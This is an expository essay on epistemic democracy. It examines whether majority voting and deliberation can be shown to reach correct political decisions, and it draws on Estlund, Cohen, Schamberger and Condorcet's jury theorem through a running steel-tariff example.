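# Can Democratic Procedures Be Shown to Find Right Answers to Political Questions?

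## What it means for a vote or a debate to find a right answer

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified partly by its tendency to reach correct decisions. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Epistemic democrats look for that tendency in majority voting, public debate, or the two together. They often trace the idea to Rousseau and Condorcet in the eighteenth century, though it took its present form only in the 1980s. The view combines two separable claims. The first, about justification, is that there is no adequate case for democracy's authority unless it has some tendency to get things right. The second, a factual claim, is that democracies do have this tendency. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, point out that accepting the first does not commit anyone to the second. The factual claim is hard to test, because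 a test seems to need a list of right answers and citizens disagree about what belongs on it.

In a referendum on a 25 percent tariff on imported steel, for example, some of the questions voters have to answer are factual. Who pays the tariff, the foreign mills or the domestic firms that buy steel? How many jobs do local steelmakers add, and how many do car-parts factories cut once their costs go up? Do other countries retaliate? Economists can study all of these questions, even if they don't always agree.

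Now suppose everybody accepts the forecast that the tariff will keep 5,000 jobs in a handful of mill towns and cost every household in the country $60 a year. To decide how to vote, people still have to make moral judgements about whether a heavy loss for a few people matters more than a light loss for millions, whether the country owes those towns something, and whether the jobs of foreign steelworkers count at all. The ballot offers only yes or no, so each vote combines a judgement about the tariff's effects with a moral one. A voter who overestimates the jobs saved and cares too little about the towns could even vote the right way because the two mistakes cancel out.

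The claim that democracy "finds the truth" has the same double meaning. A speaker in the roundtable *Epistemic Democracy and Its Critics* notes that "the truth" could mean a fact that bears on policy or a judgement about the common good.

### Cohen's framework

The modern theory began as a reply to the political scientist William Riker. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective choice, to argue that vote results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal any popular will. He held that elections exist so that people can remove officials. According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn answered that a vote could be evidence of the popular will without creating it. Joshua Cohen, who had been working on Rousseau and was the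 discussant for Coleman's paper at a 1985 conference, developed this idea into a framework in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986).

Cohen's framework has three elements. The first is a standard of correctness, some account of justice or the common good, that does not depend on current opinion or the result of the vote. An unjust tariff is still unjust if 60 percent of voters approve it. The second is a cognitive account of voting, in which a "yes" vote expresses the belief that the tariff is the correct policy by that standard, rather than a preference for the tariff, as on the usual view. A steelworker who thinks the tariff is bad for the country but votes for it to keep a job is not voting in Cohen's sense. The third is an account of decision making as a process in which people adjust their beliefs, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the right answer.

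Rousseau said something close to this in *The Social Contract*. Citizens in the assembly judge whether a proposal fits the general will, and those who lose the vote learn that they misjudged it. Cohen makes the weaker claim that majority judgement is an "imperfect procedure" for identifying the general will, so the majority can be wrong.

Later writers have loosened the third element. In *Does this democracy work?*, Williams (2025) restates it as the assumption that some democratic mechanism, such as an election, a referendum or a deliberation, will discover which decisions are correct. A vote without discussion could meet that condition, but it would meet Cohen's only if people changed their minds after seeing the count.

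The framework also leaves out the possibility that everybody votes selfishly, their interests cancel out, and a decent policy emerges. Estlund and Landemore class this as an invisible-hand account, like the textbook story about markets, and distinguish it from accounts such as Cohen's, in which voters reason about what would be right.

### Votes, debates, competence and reliability

Majority voting counts the judgements people already hold, while deliberation, the exchange of reasons before a decision, can change them. At a public meeting on the tariff, the manager of a car-parts factory might explain how more expensive steel would affect its orders, and some people would then vote differently. Real democracies use both, but evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. Condorcet's jury theorem, for example, is about counting votes and does not rely on discussion.

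The distinction between competence and reliability matters even more for what follows. *Competence* is the probability that an individual voter picks the right answer on a given class of questions. *Reliability* is the probability that a procedure, such as a majority vote, yields the right decision on that class. The two can differ widely. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, gives the example of 1,000 people who each have a 51 percent chance of answering a true/false question correctly. Estlund describes the majority as almost certain to be right, which overstates the probability. If the errors are independent, it is about 73 percent. With 10,000 equally competent people, it rises to about 98 percent.

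Adding voters can do little to improve reliability when they all depend on the same source. If every voter takes the same false figure about steel prices from one news report, a million ballots are little more reliable than that report. Reliability also depends on which options are on the ballot. A majority may be very good at picking the better of two tariff schedules but still miss a third that is better than both because nobody proposed it.

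Either number is meaningful only for a stated class of questions. The same electorate might have high competence on whether a tariff will raise the price of steel and low competence on whether the rise is fair to the people who pay it. Because deliberation changes minds, a person's competence may also change between the start of a debate and the vote.

### What could make a decision right

Epistemic democrats disagree about the standard of correctness. Estlund and Landemore allow standards ranging from objective truth about facts or morality to something a particular culture constructs and may later revise.

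At the objective end, the tariff is just or unjust whatever anyone thinks, and a whole society could be mistaken about it. Estlund uses "moral truth" in a minimal sense: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks some things are unjust already accepts moral truth in this sense.

On another account, a society's own conventions determine which answer is right. Suppose people in a country share the norm that the state should help towns whose main employer closes. The right decision on the tariff is then the one that best fits this norm and the others they share. Fifty years later, the norms might be different, and so might the right answer, without anyone having made a mistake. A vote can still go wrong on this account, because people can misapply their own norms.

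A third family of accounts appeals to what people want, or would want under better conditions. For Rousseau, the correct answer is whatever is common to the wills of all the citizens. Modern versions often rely on an imagined agreement. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and Jürgen Habermas asked what people would agree on in a discussion free of pressure and manipulation. Such a standard refers to a procedure, but Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that it can still be independent in the relevant sense, because it only has to be logically independent of the *actual* procedure that produced the decision. For example, a real referendum can fail to reach the conclusion that an ideal discussion would have reached.

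The requirement does exclude defining the right decision as whichever side wins the vote, because voting would then be 100 percent reliable by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. The right decision can still be "what most people want", provided that this means something other than the vote count. Low turnout or a badly worded question can produce a result that most people do not want.

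Cohen defined the standard using ideas from Rawls: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle, which allows inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. By that standard, the right answer to the tariff question depends largely on how the tariff affects the poorest households. Williams observes that epistemic democrats in practice usually equate correctness with justice, and that they can do so without being moral realists (people who think moral facts exist independently of us).

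A common objection is that political questions have no right answers. Estlund and Landemore reply that a sweeping denial goes too far, since it would also leave no answer to whether any society ought to be democratic or whether wars of conquest are wrong. This reply works against a general moral sceptic, but much less well against someone who thinks that questions about slavery have right answers and questions about steel tariffs mostly don't. Schwartzberg raises this narrower doubt, noting that even a sympathetic reader might think that quite few democratic questions have true answers.

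### Why not flip a coin?

One way to avoid all this is to say that democracy does not need right answers. On the view Estlund calls fair proceduralism, a democratic decision is legitimate because majority rule gives everyone an equal say, which makes it a fair way for people who disagree to decide. The decision's legitimacy does not depend on whether the resulting law is wise or just.

Estlund objects that a coin flip is fair too. Campaigns could put forward candidates and proposals as they do now, with a coin toss in place of each vote. This would be much cheaper, and it would treat everyone alike: "All have an equal chance, since no one has any." If democracy's authority came mainly from fairness, government by coin toss should have just as much authority, but almost nobody thinks it would. Democracy's authority must therefore depend on something besides fairness. A natural explanation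 is that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent, and their votes therefore to do better than the coin.

The argument depends on Estlund's assumption that a random choice between policies gives citizens no strong moral reason to obey. Most readers will probably grant it. Estlund also concedes that it is unclear whether anyone has ever defended fair proceduralism in this bare form. Defenders of fairness usually want discussion as well as equal votes. But if discussion serves only to give everybody's arguments a fair hearing, the policy could still be chosen at random afterward. If the public debated the tariff for a year and then picked at random from every option that still had some supporter, the outcome would be fair and follow a full debate, yet it would ignore whatever the debate taught people. Defenders could answer that discussion matters because it lets the better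 reasons win, but then they need a standard that makes some reasons better, and their view has become epistemic.

A different reply to the coin-flip argument is stronger. Philosophers such as Thomas Christiano and Philip Pettit connect the vote to equal status, because a society that gives each adult a vote treats no one as an inferior. A coin toss gives nobody a say, so it could not express that status in the same way. Estlund and Landemore respond that people who matter equally are also owed just laws, and that a majority can use its votes to oppress a minority. It is fair to ask equal-status theorists why the vote should outweigh that injustice, but asking does not show that no answer exists. The coin-flip argument defeats the idea that an equal chance of influence is enough, but it needs further support to defeat the equal-status view.

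The argument allows that a law can bind citizens even when it is incorrect. After a close referendum, nearly half the voters may think the result wrong, and they would see no duty to comply if only correct laws were binding. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A guilty verdict obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, and it has this force partly because trials tend to get things right. If juries reached their verdicts at random, it is hard to see why anybody should respect them.

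### Three claims of different strength

"Democracy tends to get things right" can mean several things, and each would take different evidence to establish.

The weakest claim is that democracy picks the right answer more often than a random choice would. That means more than 50 percent of the time with two options, and more than 25 percent of the time with four equally likely options.

A stronger claim is that democracy does better than any other fair procedure. A harder rival to beat than the coin is a lottery in which everybody fills in a ballot on the tariff and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the matter. Each voter has an equal chance of deciding, and the lottery's reliability equals the voters' average competence. If that average is 55 percent, the lottery beats the coin, and majority voting has to do better than 55 percent to beat the lottery. Estlund likewise requires democracy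 to be better than random and also the most accurate of the procedures acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

The most ambitious claim is that democracy outperforms epistocracy, the rule of people judged more knowledgeable, or a system that gives them extra votes. Williams attributes a claim of this sort to Hélène Landemore and to Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann. Estlund does not make it, and allows that some group of experts might well be more accurate than any democratic procedure. He argues that their accuracy would not entitle them to govern, because other citizens can reasonably doubt that they are the experts.

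How much a defender of democracy has to prove therefore depends on what else the defender believes. Someone who relies on accuracy alone has to show that no group of experts would do better, but someone who also values equal status, or who thinks that citizens could never agree on who the experts are, can make a weaker claim about accuracy. Even the weakest claim is about how real electorates perform. Estlund and Landemore describe Estlund's view that democracies pass the better-than-random test as a conjecture.

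## Why there is no agreed answer key for political decisions

To test the conjecture that democracies do better than chance, someone would have to mark each of their decisions right or wrong. Teachers can do this with a maths test because they have an answer key. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), argues that citizens have no such key for politics, and illustrates the problem with car mechanics. If one mechanic gets your car running smoothly and another fails, you can tell which is better without knowing anything about engines, since everyone agrees that a car should run smoothly. Some politicians are likewise better than others at cutting taxes, mending relations with a rival country or toughening prison sentences. But a wise ruler would also have to know which of these things to do and when, and citizens disagree about that. If a finance minister cuts taxes by a third,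 some people will think she has succeeded and others will think she has done serious harm.

Applied to voting, the argument has four premises:

1. A defence of democracy as reliable has to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. (Philosophers call this requirement *public justification*.)
2. By the jury theorem, a large majority of independent voters choosing between two options is almost certain to be right if their average competence is above 50 percent, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.
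3. To find out which side of 50 percent the voters are on, somebody has to compare their answers with the right ones.
4. Reasonable citizens disagree about the right answers to political questions.

So nobody can show, using reasons all reasonable citizens could accept, that voters are competent enough for the theorem to support majority rule. Voting was supposed to reveal the right answers, but we would need to know those answers already to check whether it does.

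Among 10,000 independent voters, lowering each voter's chance of being right from 51 to 49 percent cuts the chance of a correct majority from about 98 percent to about 2 percent. With an answer key, a poll of 10,000 people could easily distinguish these two electorates, because its standard error is only half a percentage point. Without one, even a poll of the whole country would show only how many people support the steel tariff, not whether they are right.

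We don't know whether real voters are right more than 50 percent of the time. They may well be, and Estlund does not claim that they fall below it. He points out that the habits of thought that let people do better than a coin flip can also make them do worse. If most voters assume that foreigners always pay a tariff, for example, they will be wrong about who bears the cost in case after case, while someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

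Estlund thinks we can't avoid the problem by looking at credentials instead of answers. Thought and experience improve people's judgement, but people with the same education and experience still disagree, and an outsider can't tell which of them to believe. This is a good reason not to rank one economist above another, but a weaker reason not to rank economists as a group above people who have never thought about trade, at least on who pays a tariff. Comparing each voter with the majority doesn't help either, because we would first have to know that the majority was usually right.

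Estlund still defended epistemic democracy despite this, although he writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that there is "no hope" of making democracy a supreme device for solving political problems.

### Political truth and who knows it

The argument began as an objection to rule by the wise. Its supporters believe that political claims can be true or false, that a few people know the truth much better than everyone else, and that this knowledge is a strong reason to give them power. Democrats have attacked each of these beliefs. The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected the idea of an objective social good, partly because it could justify government by an elite. Socrates thought that nobody had enough wisdom to rule. Some democrats say that wisdom is spread equally, or that taking part in politics improves people's character so much that the quality of the decisions matters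 less.

Estlund thinks all of these are poor objections to rely on. Denying that there is political truth, or that anybody knows it, means taking a side in an old philosophical dispute, which most people who oppose dictatorship don't want to do. People can also have equal moral worth without being equally wise. *The Federalist*, the essays written in defence of the US Constitution, argued that judges should have unlimited terms because very few people have both the learning and the integrity the job requires. And taking part in politics is unlikely to improve citizens' characters if they believe the system makes bad decisions.

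So he grants, for the sake of argument, that there are political truths and that some people know them better than others. But he disputes that enough other people can tell who the wise are, which rule by the wise requires in practice. He first argues that you can recognise someone's political knowledge only if you can check it yourself, in which case you don't need their help. He then retreats from this strong claim, because most of us think it is possible, though difficult, to work out who is wiser about politics. He settles on the claim that "no knower is so knowable as to be known by all reasonable people." That is, for any proposed expert on what society ought to do, some reasonable people could doubt the expert's authority.

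Some kinds of authority do pass this test. If you look pale, I can reasonably believe you feel ill. If you then tell me you feel fine, and I have no reason to think you are lying, I ought to change my mind. Estlund argues that nobody can settle the justice of the steel tariff by announcing an opinion, the way you can settle how you feel.

A person can be confident about the tariff, with good reason, and still be unable to convince everyone else. Williams (2022), in *The Problem of Political Credibility*, compares this to a defendant who knows that he is innocent but fails to persuade the jury. Estlund's argument applies only when the confident person wants power over others, because Estlund holds that each reasonable citizen is owed a reason that he or she could accept.

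Much therefore depends on who counts as reasonable, which Estlund deliberately leaves vague. If people who dismiss overwhelming evidence count, almost nothing passes the test, not even the town engineer's opinion about whether a bridge will stand. If only people who follow the evidence count, some experts on the effects of tariffs might pass. Even then, it is hard to think of anyone whose authority on the *fairness* of tariffs would pass, since well-informed and careful people disagree about that too.

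### Judging the process instead of the decisions

Scientists can defend the design of an experiment without knowing how it will turn out. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, asks whether epistemic democrats could similarly show, without assuming any controversial view of what the outcomes should be, that democratic procedures tend to produce reasonable outcomes.

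In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, for example, researchers might assign 2,000 patients at random to the drug or a placebo, without telling anyone who got which. The reasons for this design are equally good whether or not the drug works, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can agree on it beforehand and accept the result afterwards. Supporters and opponents of the steel tariff could agree on quite a lot about how to run a referendum. Both might want voters to have accurate figures, hear the other side and make up their own minds.

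They would find it much harder to agree on how much all this improves the voters' judgement. The enthusiast and the sceptic both accept that blood pressure is what to measure, and they can test the pressure cuff on other patients, but the two sides in the referendum disagree about what matters. Suppose that the campaign keeps returning to the $60 that the tariff will cost each household. This draws attention to the main issue if a dollar lost in one household matters as much as a dollar lost in any other, but distracts voters from it if the country has a special debt to its mill towns. Nobody can say that the campaign made voters more competent without taking a view on which of these is right.

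Ingham concludes that any convincing epistemic argument for democracy would have to presuppose answers to divisive political questions. The tariff example supports a slightly weaker conclusion. On almost anyone's view, accurate figures and open debate give us some reason to expect better decisions, but we can't tell from them how often the decisions are right, or even whether more than half are right.

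Williams makes a similar point about the 2016 referendum in which Britain voted to leave the European Union. Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that lies in the campaign may have led voters to choose wrongly. The Leave side's figure for the cost of membership, for instance, left out Britain's rebate. Williams agrees that lies like this make a referendum less reliable, other things being equal. But we cannot tell from the lies alone whether they turned a right decision into a wrong one. They may have swayed too few people to change the result, or they may have pushed mistaken voters towards the right answer.

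### The thermometer problem

Williams traces the difficulty to a general problem about measurement. To learn the temperature of some water, chemists need an accurate thermometer. To check the thermometer's accuracy, they have to compare its reading with the water's true temperature, which they can't know without an accurate thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how scientists dealt with this circle in practice. Another philosopher, Julian Reiss, describes it generally as needing a trustworthy procedure to learn the value of a quantity, while needing that value to find out whether the procedure is trustworthy.

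In the political version, citizens have to know that an election was reliable before they can infer from the result that the decision was correct. But to check that the election was reliable, they have to know that the decision was correct.

Chemists could avoid this circularity by defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows. The thermometer could then never be wrong, yet scientists have repeatedly replaced thermometers with more accurate ones. Epistemic democrats reject the political equivalent, which is to define the correct decision as whatever wins the vote.

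A more promising idea is to find a fixed point, such as the boiling point of water, that chemists can recognise without a thermometer. However, impurities change the boiling point, and a thermometer that is right at 100 degrees may be wrong at 50 if the mercury expands unevenly. In politics, the nearest thing to a fixed point is a disaster that nearly everybody wants to avoid, such as a famine. But a government that prevents famines may still be bad at setting tariffs.

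### Does the argument prove too much?

This circularity alone does not make measurement impossible, since chemists measure temperature very well despite it. They started with rough judgements and, over many years, corrected their thermometers and fixed points against each other. Williams thinks epistemic democrats should attempt something similar.

The chemists, though, had the advantage of starting from judgements that were crude but shared. Anyone can feel that one bowl of water is much hotter than another, and early investigators noticed that liquids expanded as they felt warmer. People's political judgements differ from the start. A steelworker and the owner of a car-parts factory can read the same accurate report on the tariff and still disagree about whether the tariff is fair.

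Williams argues that social scientists can routinely trust the inputs to their models without checking every one against the results because other researchers have already tested similar inputs in similar models. Nobody has a comparable stock of tested judgements about justice. Measuring an election may also change it, whereas water stays at the same temperature whatever chemists publish about it. If experts announced that a country's elections were unreliable, conscientious citizens might stop studying the issues, and the elections would get worse.

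Criminal verdicts are harder to check than thermometer readings but easier to check than voters' decisions. Courts usually have no independent way to check a verdict, but DNA tests have shown that some convictions were mistaken. Duncan Black, one of the founders of social choice theory, wrote in 1958 that we can imagine a test of whether a judge decided correctly, whereas "in the case of elections no such test is conceivable." He inferred that the probability of a voter's being correct has no definite meaning. Estlund's argument requires only the weaker claim that citizens cannot agree on the test.

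Politics therefore differs from thermometry because of the disagreement, not the circularity. This limits the argument's reach. Economists may be able to supply an answer key that most reasonable people would accept for whether the tariff will raise the price of steel. Nobody needs a key to decide whether a famine is bad. But there is no key, and no obvious way to get one, for whether 5,000 jobs in the mill towns justify a cost of $60 to every household. The argument is strongest against claims about "political decisions" in general, which cover all three kinds of question.

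### What the missing key means for rule by experts

John Stuart Mill proposed a mild form of epistocracy, in which educated citizens would have extra votes. Estlund replies that this proposal has the same gap as the jury theorem, because we would have to know who gets political questions right to know which citizens deserve extra votes for their political wisdom. The gap also affects the flat claim that voters do worse than chance, since that is also a claim about how often they are right.

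Estlund adds that the jury theorem would be awkward for defenders of democracy to rely on even if they could show that it applied. Anyone with enough information to show that voters' average chance of being right is above 50 percent would probably also know something about which voters were lowering the average. In many cases, taking the vote away from those people would make the majority more accurate.

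Peter (2016) presents this as a dilemma in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, and the only question is whether the bridge would be stable. If the town engineer can answer it, a vote would be pointless or even crazy. More generally, if somebody has the authority to say which decision is correct, we can either follow that person, which is not democratic, or vote anyway for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Peter finds the same thought in the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who wrote in 1955 that if people could know an objective common good, "democracy would not be possible." On this view, having an answer key would not help democrats, because it would make voting redundant.

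But a key can be useful without covering every question. Doctors can check a new blood test on 200 patients whose illness surgeons later confirmed, and then use it on patients who have not had surgery. Knowledge can also arrive too late to replace a vote. Economists in 2040 might agree that a tariff introduced in 2026 had failed to save any jobs, even though no expert could have known this in 2026. We could use a partial or late key to check an electorate's record, but not to decide the next question. Peter's dilemma therefore applies where an expert knows the answer to the question on the ballot before the vote. Anyone who relies on a partial key must instead show that voters do about as well on the questions it leaves out.

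Williams treats the lack of an answer key as a problem for both democrats and epistocrats, but it is worse for epistocrats, because their whole case for giving some citizens more power than others is that those citizens are wiser. Democrats who cannot prove that voters are reliable can still defend an equal vote as fair or as an expression of equal status. Epistocrats might instead make the more modest claim that people who know more facts are more likely to choose well. But a survey that shows who knows more facts about trade cannot by itself show who is a better judge of what the country owes its mill towns.

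### Comparing instead of measuring

Perhaps we can find out that democracy is more reliable than some alternative without finding out how reliable it is, just as you can tell which of two suitcases is heavier by lifting them, without knowing what either weighs. Williams allows that in a debate with epistocrats, democrats need only show that the evidence favours their side.

This does not help with some comparisons, such as the one between majority rule and a lottery in which a single ballot, drawn at random, decides the matter. If 10,000 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, majority rule is far more reliable than the lottery, but if they are each right 49 percent of the time, it is far less reliable. So we can't say which procedure is better without knowing whether average competence is above or below 50 percent, which was the original problem.

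Voters and experts are also hard to compare, because many of the decisions on which they differ also divide other reasonable people. If the electorate and a council of economists would both reject a plan that was certain to cause a famine, both are correct, but we learn nothing about which is better. To learn that, we need decisions on which they differ, such as a tariff that the voters approve and the council rejects. It is much easier to compare democracies with governments whose disasters hardly anyone would defend.

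In *What is democratic reliability?*, Gerlsbeck (2018) proposes comparing each decision with the status quo. Suppose economic growth is slow, people are unhappy about it, and a stimulus package and a tax cut would each speed it up by different amounts. Citizens may never agree which is better, but they can agree that either would be an improvement. The same approach could work for high unemployment, homelessness or violent crime.

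Improvements are easier to recognise than best solutions, but they are also easier to produce by luck. In Gerlsbeck's example, a government that tossed a coin between the stimulus and the tax cut would improve matters every time. To show that voters do better than chance, we would need cases in which they avoided several available options that would have made things worse. We would also need people to agree about the whole effect of a decision. A tariff that reopens a steel mill improves the mill town, but someone who pays more for a car may not call the result an improvement.

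### Would another account of rightness supply the key?

Some of the difficulty might come from the idea that political decisions answer to moral facts, which nobody can observe directly. If the right decision were instead the one that fits a society's conventions, or the one that most people favour, pollsters could go out and discover it. Schamberger (2023), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, examines these possibilities and argues that the jury theorem fails to support democracy on any of them. (Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.)

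Schamberger starts from moral realism. If moral facts are independent of us, they should not change between elections or across national borders. If voters and members of parliament met the conditions of the jury theorem, democracies would therefore agree closely with one another. But some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused to, and economic policy often swings back and forth when governments change. At least one condition must therefore fail, and Schamberger doubts that average competence is above 50 percent.

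This argument is attractive because it needs no answer key. If one parliament legalises euthanasia, another bans it, and the right answer is the same for both, then one of them is wrong, even if no one can tell which. Two parliaments that were each right 99 percent of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would disagree on only about 2 percent of yes-or-no questions.

A realist could answer that the right decision depends on local circumstances. A rich country with a stagnant economy might be right to spend more, while a heavily indebted one would be wrong to. Schamberger accepts this but doubts that it explains much. If members of the British parliament and the US Congress swapped seats, after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well, the British politicians would probably spend more on health care and less on the military, and shorten most prison sentences.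 The decisions would be very different even though the circumstances were the same. This is only a guess, though a plausible one.

Even when democracies converge on a policy, we would need an answer key to tell whether the change is moral progress or a passing fashion. One could argue that democracies are still young and are slowly converging on the truth. Same-sex marriage seems to fit, since the number of countries that allow it has grown and, Schamberger says, no parliament has repealed its own law permitting it. But many democracies have also moved together towards protectionism and tighter immigration limits, which most political philosophers would probably not call progress.

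The best reply is that the disagreement rules out much less than Schamberger suggests. Two parliaments that were each right 80 percent of the time, and erred independently, would disagree on 32 percent of questions, so frequent disagreement is compatible with doing far better than chance. It does rule out the near-certainty that the jury theorem predicts for large groups of competent, independent voters, but independence may be the condition that fails. Members of parliament mostly follow their parties, so a chamber of 600 may contain only a handful of separate judgements. If five parties of equal size each judged correctly 60 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 68 percent of the time. Schamberger acknowledges that a condition other than competence may be at fault, but still holds that realists cannot use the theorem to defend even the weaker claim that democracies do better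 than other regimes. Realists can at least keep the weaker claim as a possibility, though they cannot prove it this way, since two parliaments that were each right only 20 percent of the time would also disagree on 32 percent of questions.

If there are no such independent facts, a decision might instead be right because it fits a society's own norms or the views of its majority. Schamberger grants that politicians could be competent by this standard, since they have polls and advisers to tell them what the public thinks. But the jury theorem also assumes that people vote sincerely for the option they believe is correct, and politicians often vote on other grounds. They may follow their consciences, their party or their own idea of the national interest, all of which can differ from the community's norms and the majority's wishes. Schamberger concludes that we cannot expect them to be both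 competent and sincere.

Schamberger thinks that people who vote for reasons other than the community's norms will probably only rarely choose what those norms recommend. This seems too pessimistic about competence, because when there are only two options, a vote cast for unrelated reasons will match the norms about half the time. Most people also learn much of their conscience from the society they live in. If a fifth of the members try to follow the norms and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the rest vote for unrelated reasons, average competence is still 56 percent. The majority's view is even easier to find in a referendum, because each citizen can vote for what seems right to them.

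A serious drawback of the conventional and majority standards, however, is that anyone who accepts either has to say that a ban on same-sex marriage is correct wherever prevailing norms, or most people, condemn such marriages. Campaigners against the ban could complain that parliament had misread public opinion, but not that public opinion was unjust.

A poll would also fail to give citizens an answer key they could all accept. Suppose it found that 70 percent believe the state should help towns whose main employer closes. Someone who thinks shared norms make decisions right might then judge the steel tariff correct, but a person who thinks the tariff is unjust to poor households would reply that the poll only showed how many people hold a mistaken view.

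## Mathematical arguments that majorities and diverse groups get things right

Many epistemic democrats use mathematics to try to show that groups get things right, without first having to establish what the right answers are. They make assumptions about the voters, such as how often each one is right, and prove that a group of these voters will be right more often than its members. The oldest proof of this kind is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. A much newer theorem, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, concerns people who solve problems together, and some philosophers use it to defend public deliberation.

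### The jury theorem

Suppose n people vote between two options, exactly one of which is right. Each of them picks the right one with probability p, and one person's error does not make another's more likely. If n is odd, so that there are no ties, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With five such voters, the figure is 68.3 percent.

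As the group grows, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 if p is above one half (Condorcet's theorem) and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

Groups of 10,000 voters at 51 percent and at 49 percent differ so sharply because chance matters little in a large group. At 51 percent, we should expect about 5,100 voters to be right, and chance typically moves this number by only about 50 (one standard deviation). The majority is wrong only if the number falls about two standard deviations below 5,100, so it is right about 97.7 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles any tie. At 49 percent, the majority is right only if the number rises about two standard deviations above the expected 4,900, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time. For 100,000 voters at 51 percent, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) put the probability of a correct majority at about 0.99999999987.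 They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since no real electorate is that reliable.

One unrealistic premise is that everybody is equally competent. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers five people, two of whom are right 90 percent of the time and three 60 percent of the time. Their majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, so either of the two better judges would do slightly better alone. If those two had three votes each, the group would be right 92.7 percent of the time, because the other three would matter only when the two disagreed. But as with Mill's scheme, someone would have to know who deserves the extra votes. The theorem's conclusion still holds for a very large electorate if average competence stays above one half, but adding weaker voters can make a group less accurate as it grows.

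Whether a majority is likely to be right also depends on how the question divides up the options. Suppose the ballot asks whether the tariff on steel should be exactly 25 percent or some other figure. Even if 25 percent is right, most people will probably choose "some other figure", because any one exact figure seems unlikely to be right. Estlund calls this the disjunction problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in *Jury Theorems* that it arises only when one option is far more specific than the other.

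The votes also have to be sincere, but people who want the right result sometimes have a reason to vote against their own opinion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent people think he is innocent, which makes his guilt less likely than she thought, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit someone they all believed guilty. This is less of a worry in a national election, where a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight wish to vote honestly outweighs such calculations.

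### Why a secret ballot does not make votes independent

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but independence requires more. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the economists all study the same bank balance sheets, and the sheets make the banks look healthier than they are, most will be wrong together. The same thing can happen if they all use the same faulty theory, or even if the weather gives them all a headache. Anyone who learns that one economist got it wrong then has a reason to expect that the others did too.

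A little shared influence is enough to make the theorem's conclusion fail. Suppose each voter would be right 51 percent of the time if left alone, but has some chance of following a well-known columnist instead. According to a result that Dietrich and Spiekermann report, a very large electorate remains almost certain to be right only if that chance is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a voter's chance of being right alone. Here the limit is about 2 percent. Above it, the majority will almost certainly be wrong whenever the columnist is wrong. If voters would be right 60 percent of the time on their own, the limit rises to about 17 percent.

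A natural way to restore independence is to hold the shared influences fixed. Once we specify the balance sheets, the theories and the weather, only private matters vary, such as how well each economist slept, and these are plausibly independent. However, Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this undermines the other premise.

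When a jury hears one particular case, with the evidence and discussion fixed, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But their competence is then the probability that they are right *on this evidence*, and if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera, that probability is far below one half. If we instead draw a case at random from all criminal trials, jurors are probably right more than half the time, since misleading evidence is fairly rare. But then their errors are no longer independent. If we learn that 99 of 100 jurors got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, and the last juror probably got it wrong too.

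So we have good reason to believe in independence when the question is fixed and in competence when it varies, but the theorem requires both at once. The two assumptions are logically compatible, since they could both hold if evidence never misled anybody. On political questions, however, evidence sometimes does mislead people.

Dietrich also thinks that finding out whether voters are competent on a specific question may be even harder than finding out the answer, which is a worse problem for anyone hoping to validate a particular vote. Suppose every newspaper report points towards the steel tariff, so that nearly everyone is going to vote for it. An observer can infer that average competence on this question is close to 1 or close to 0, but cannot tell which without knowing whether the tariff is right.

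Dietrich is more optimistic over a wide range of questions. People who noticed that they were usually wrong could start voting against their first judgement, so being worse than chance ought to be unstable. But they would have to notice, and voters, unlike weather forecasters, never find out that they were wrong about a question such as what the country owes its mill towns. Romaniega Sancho adds that people tend to overestimate how often they are right, and that even those who recognised the problem might be reluctant to reverse their votes.

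### Larger groups that do better but can still be wrong

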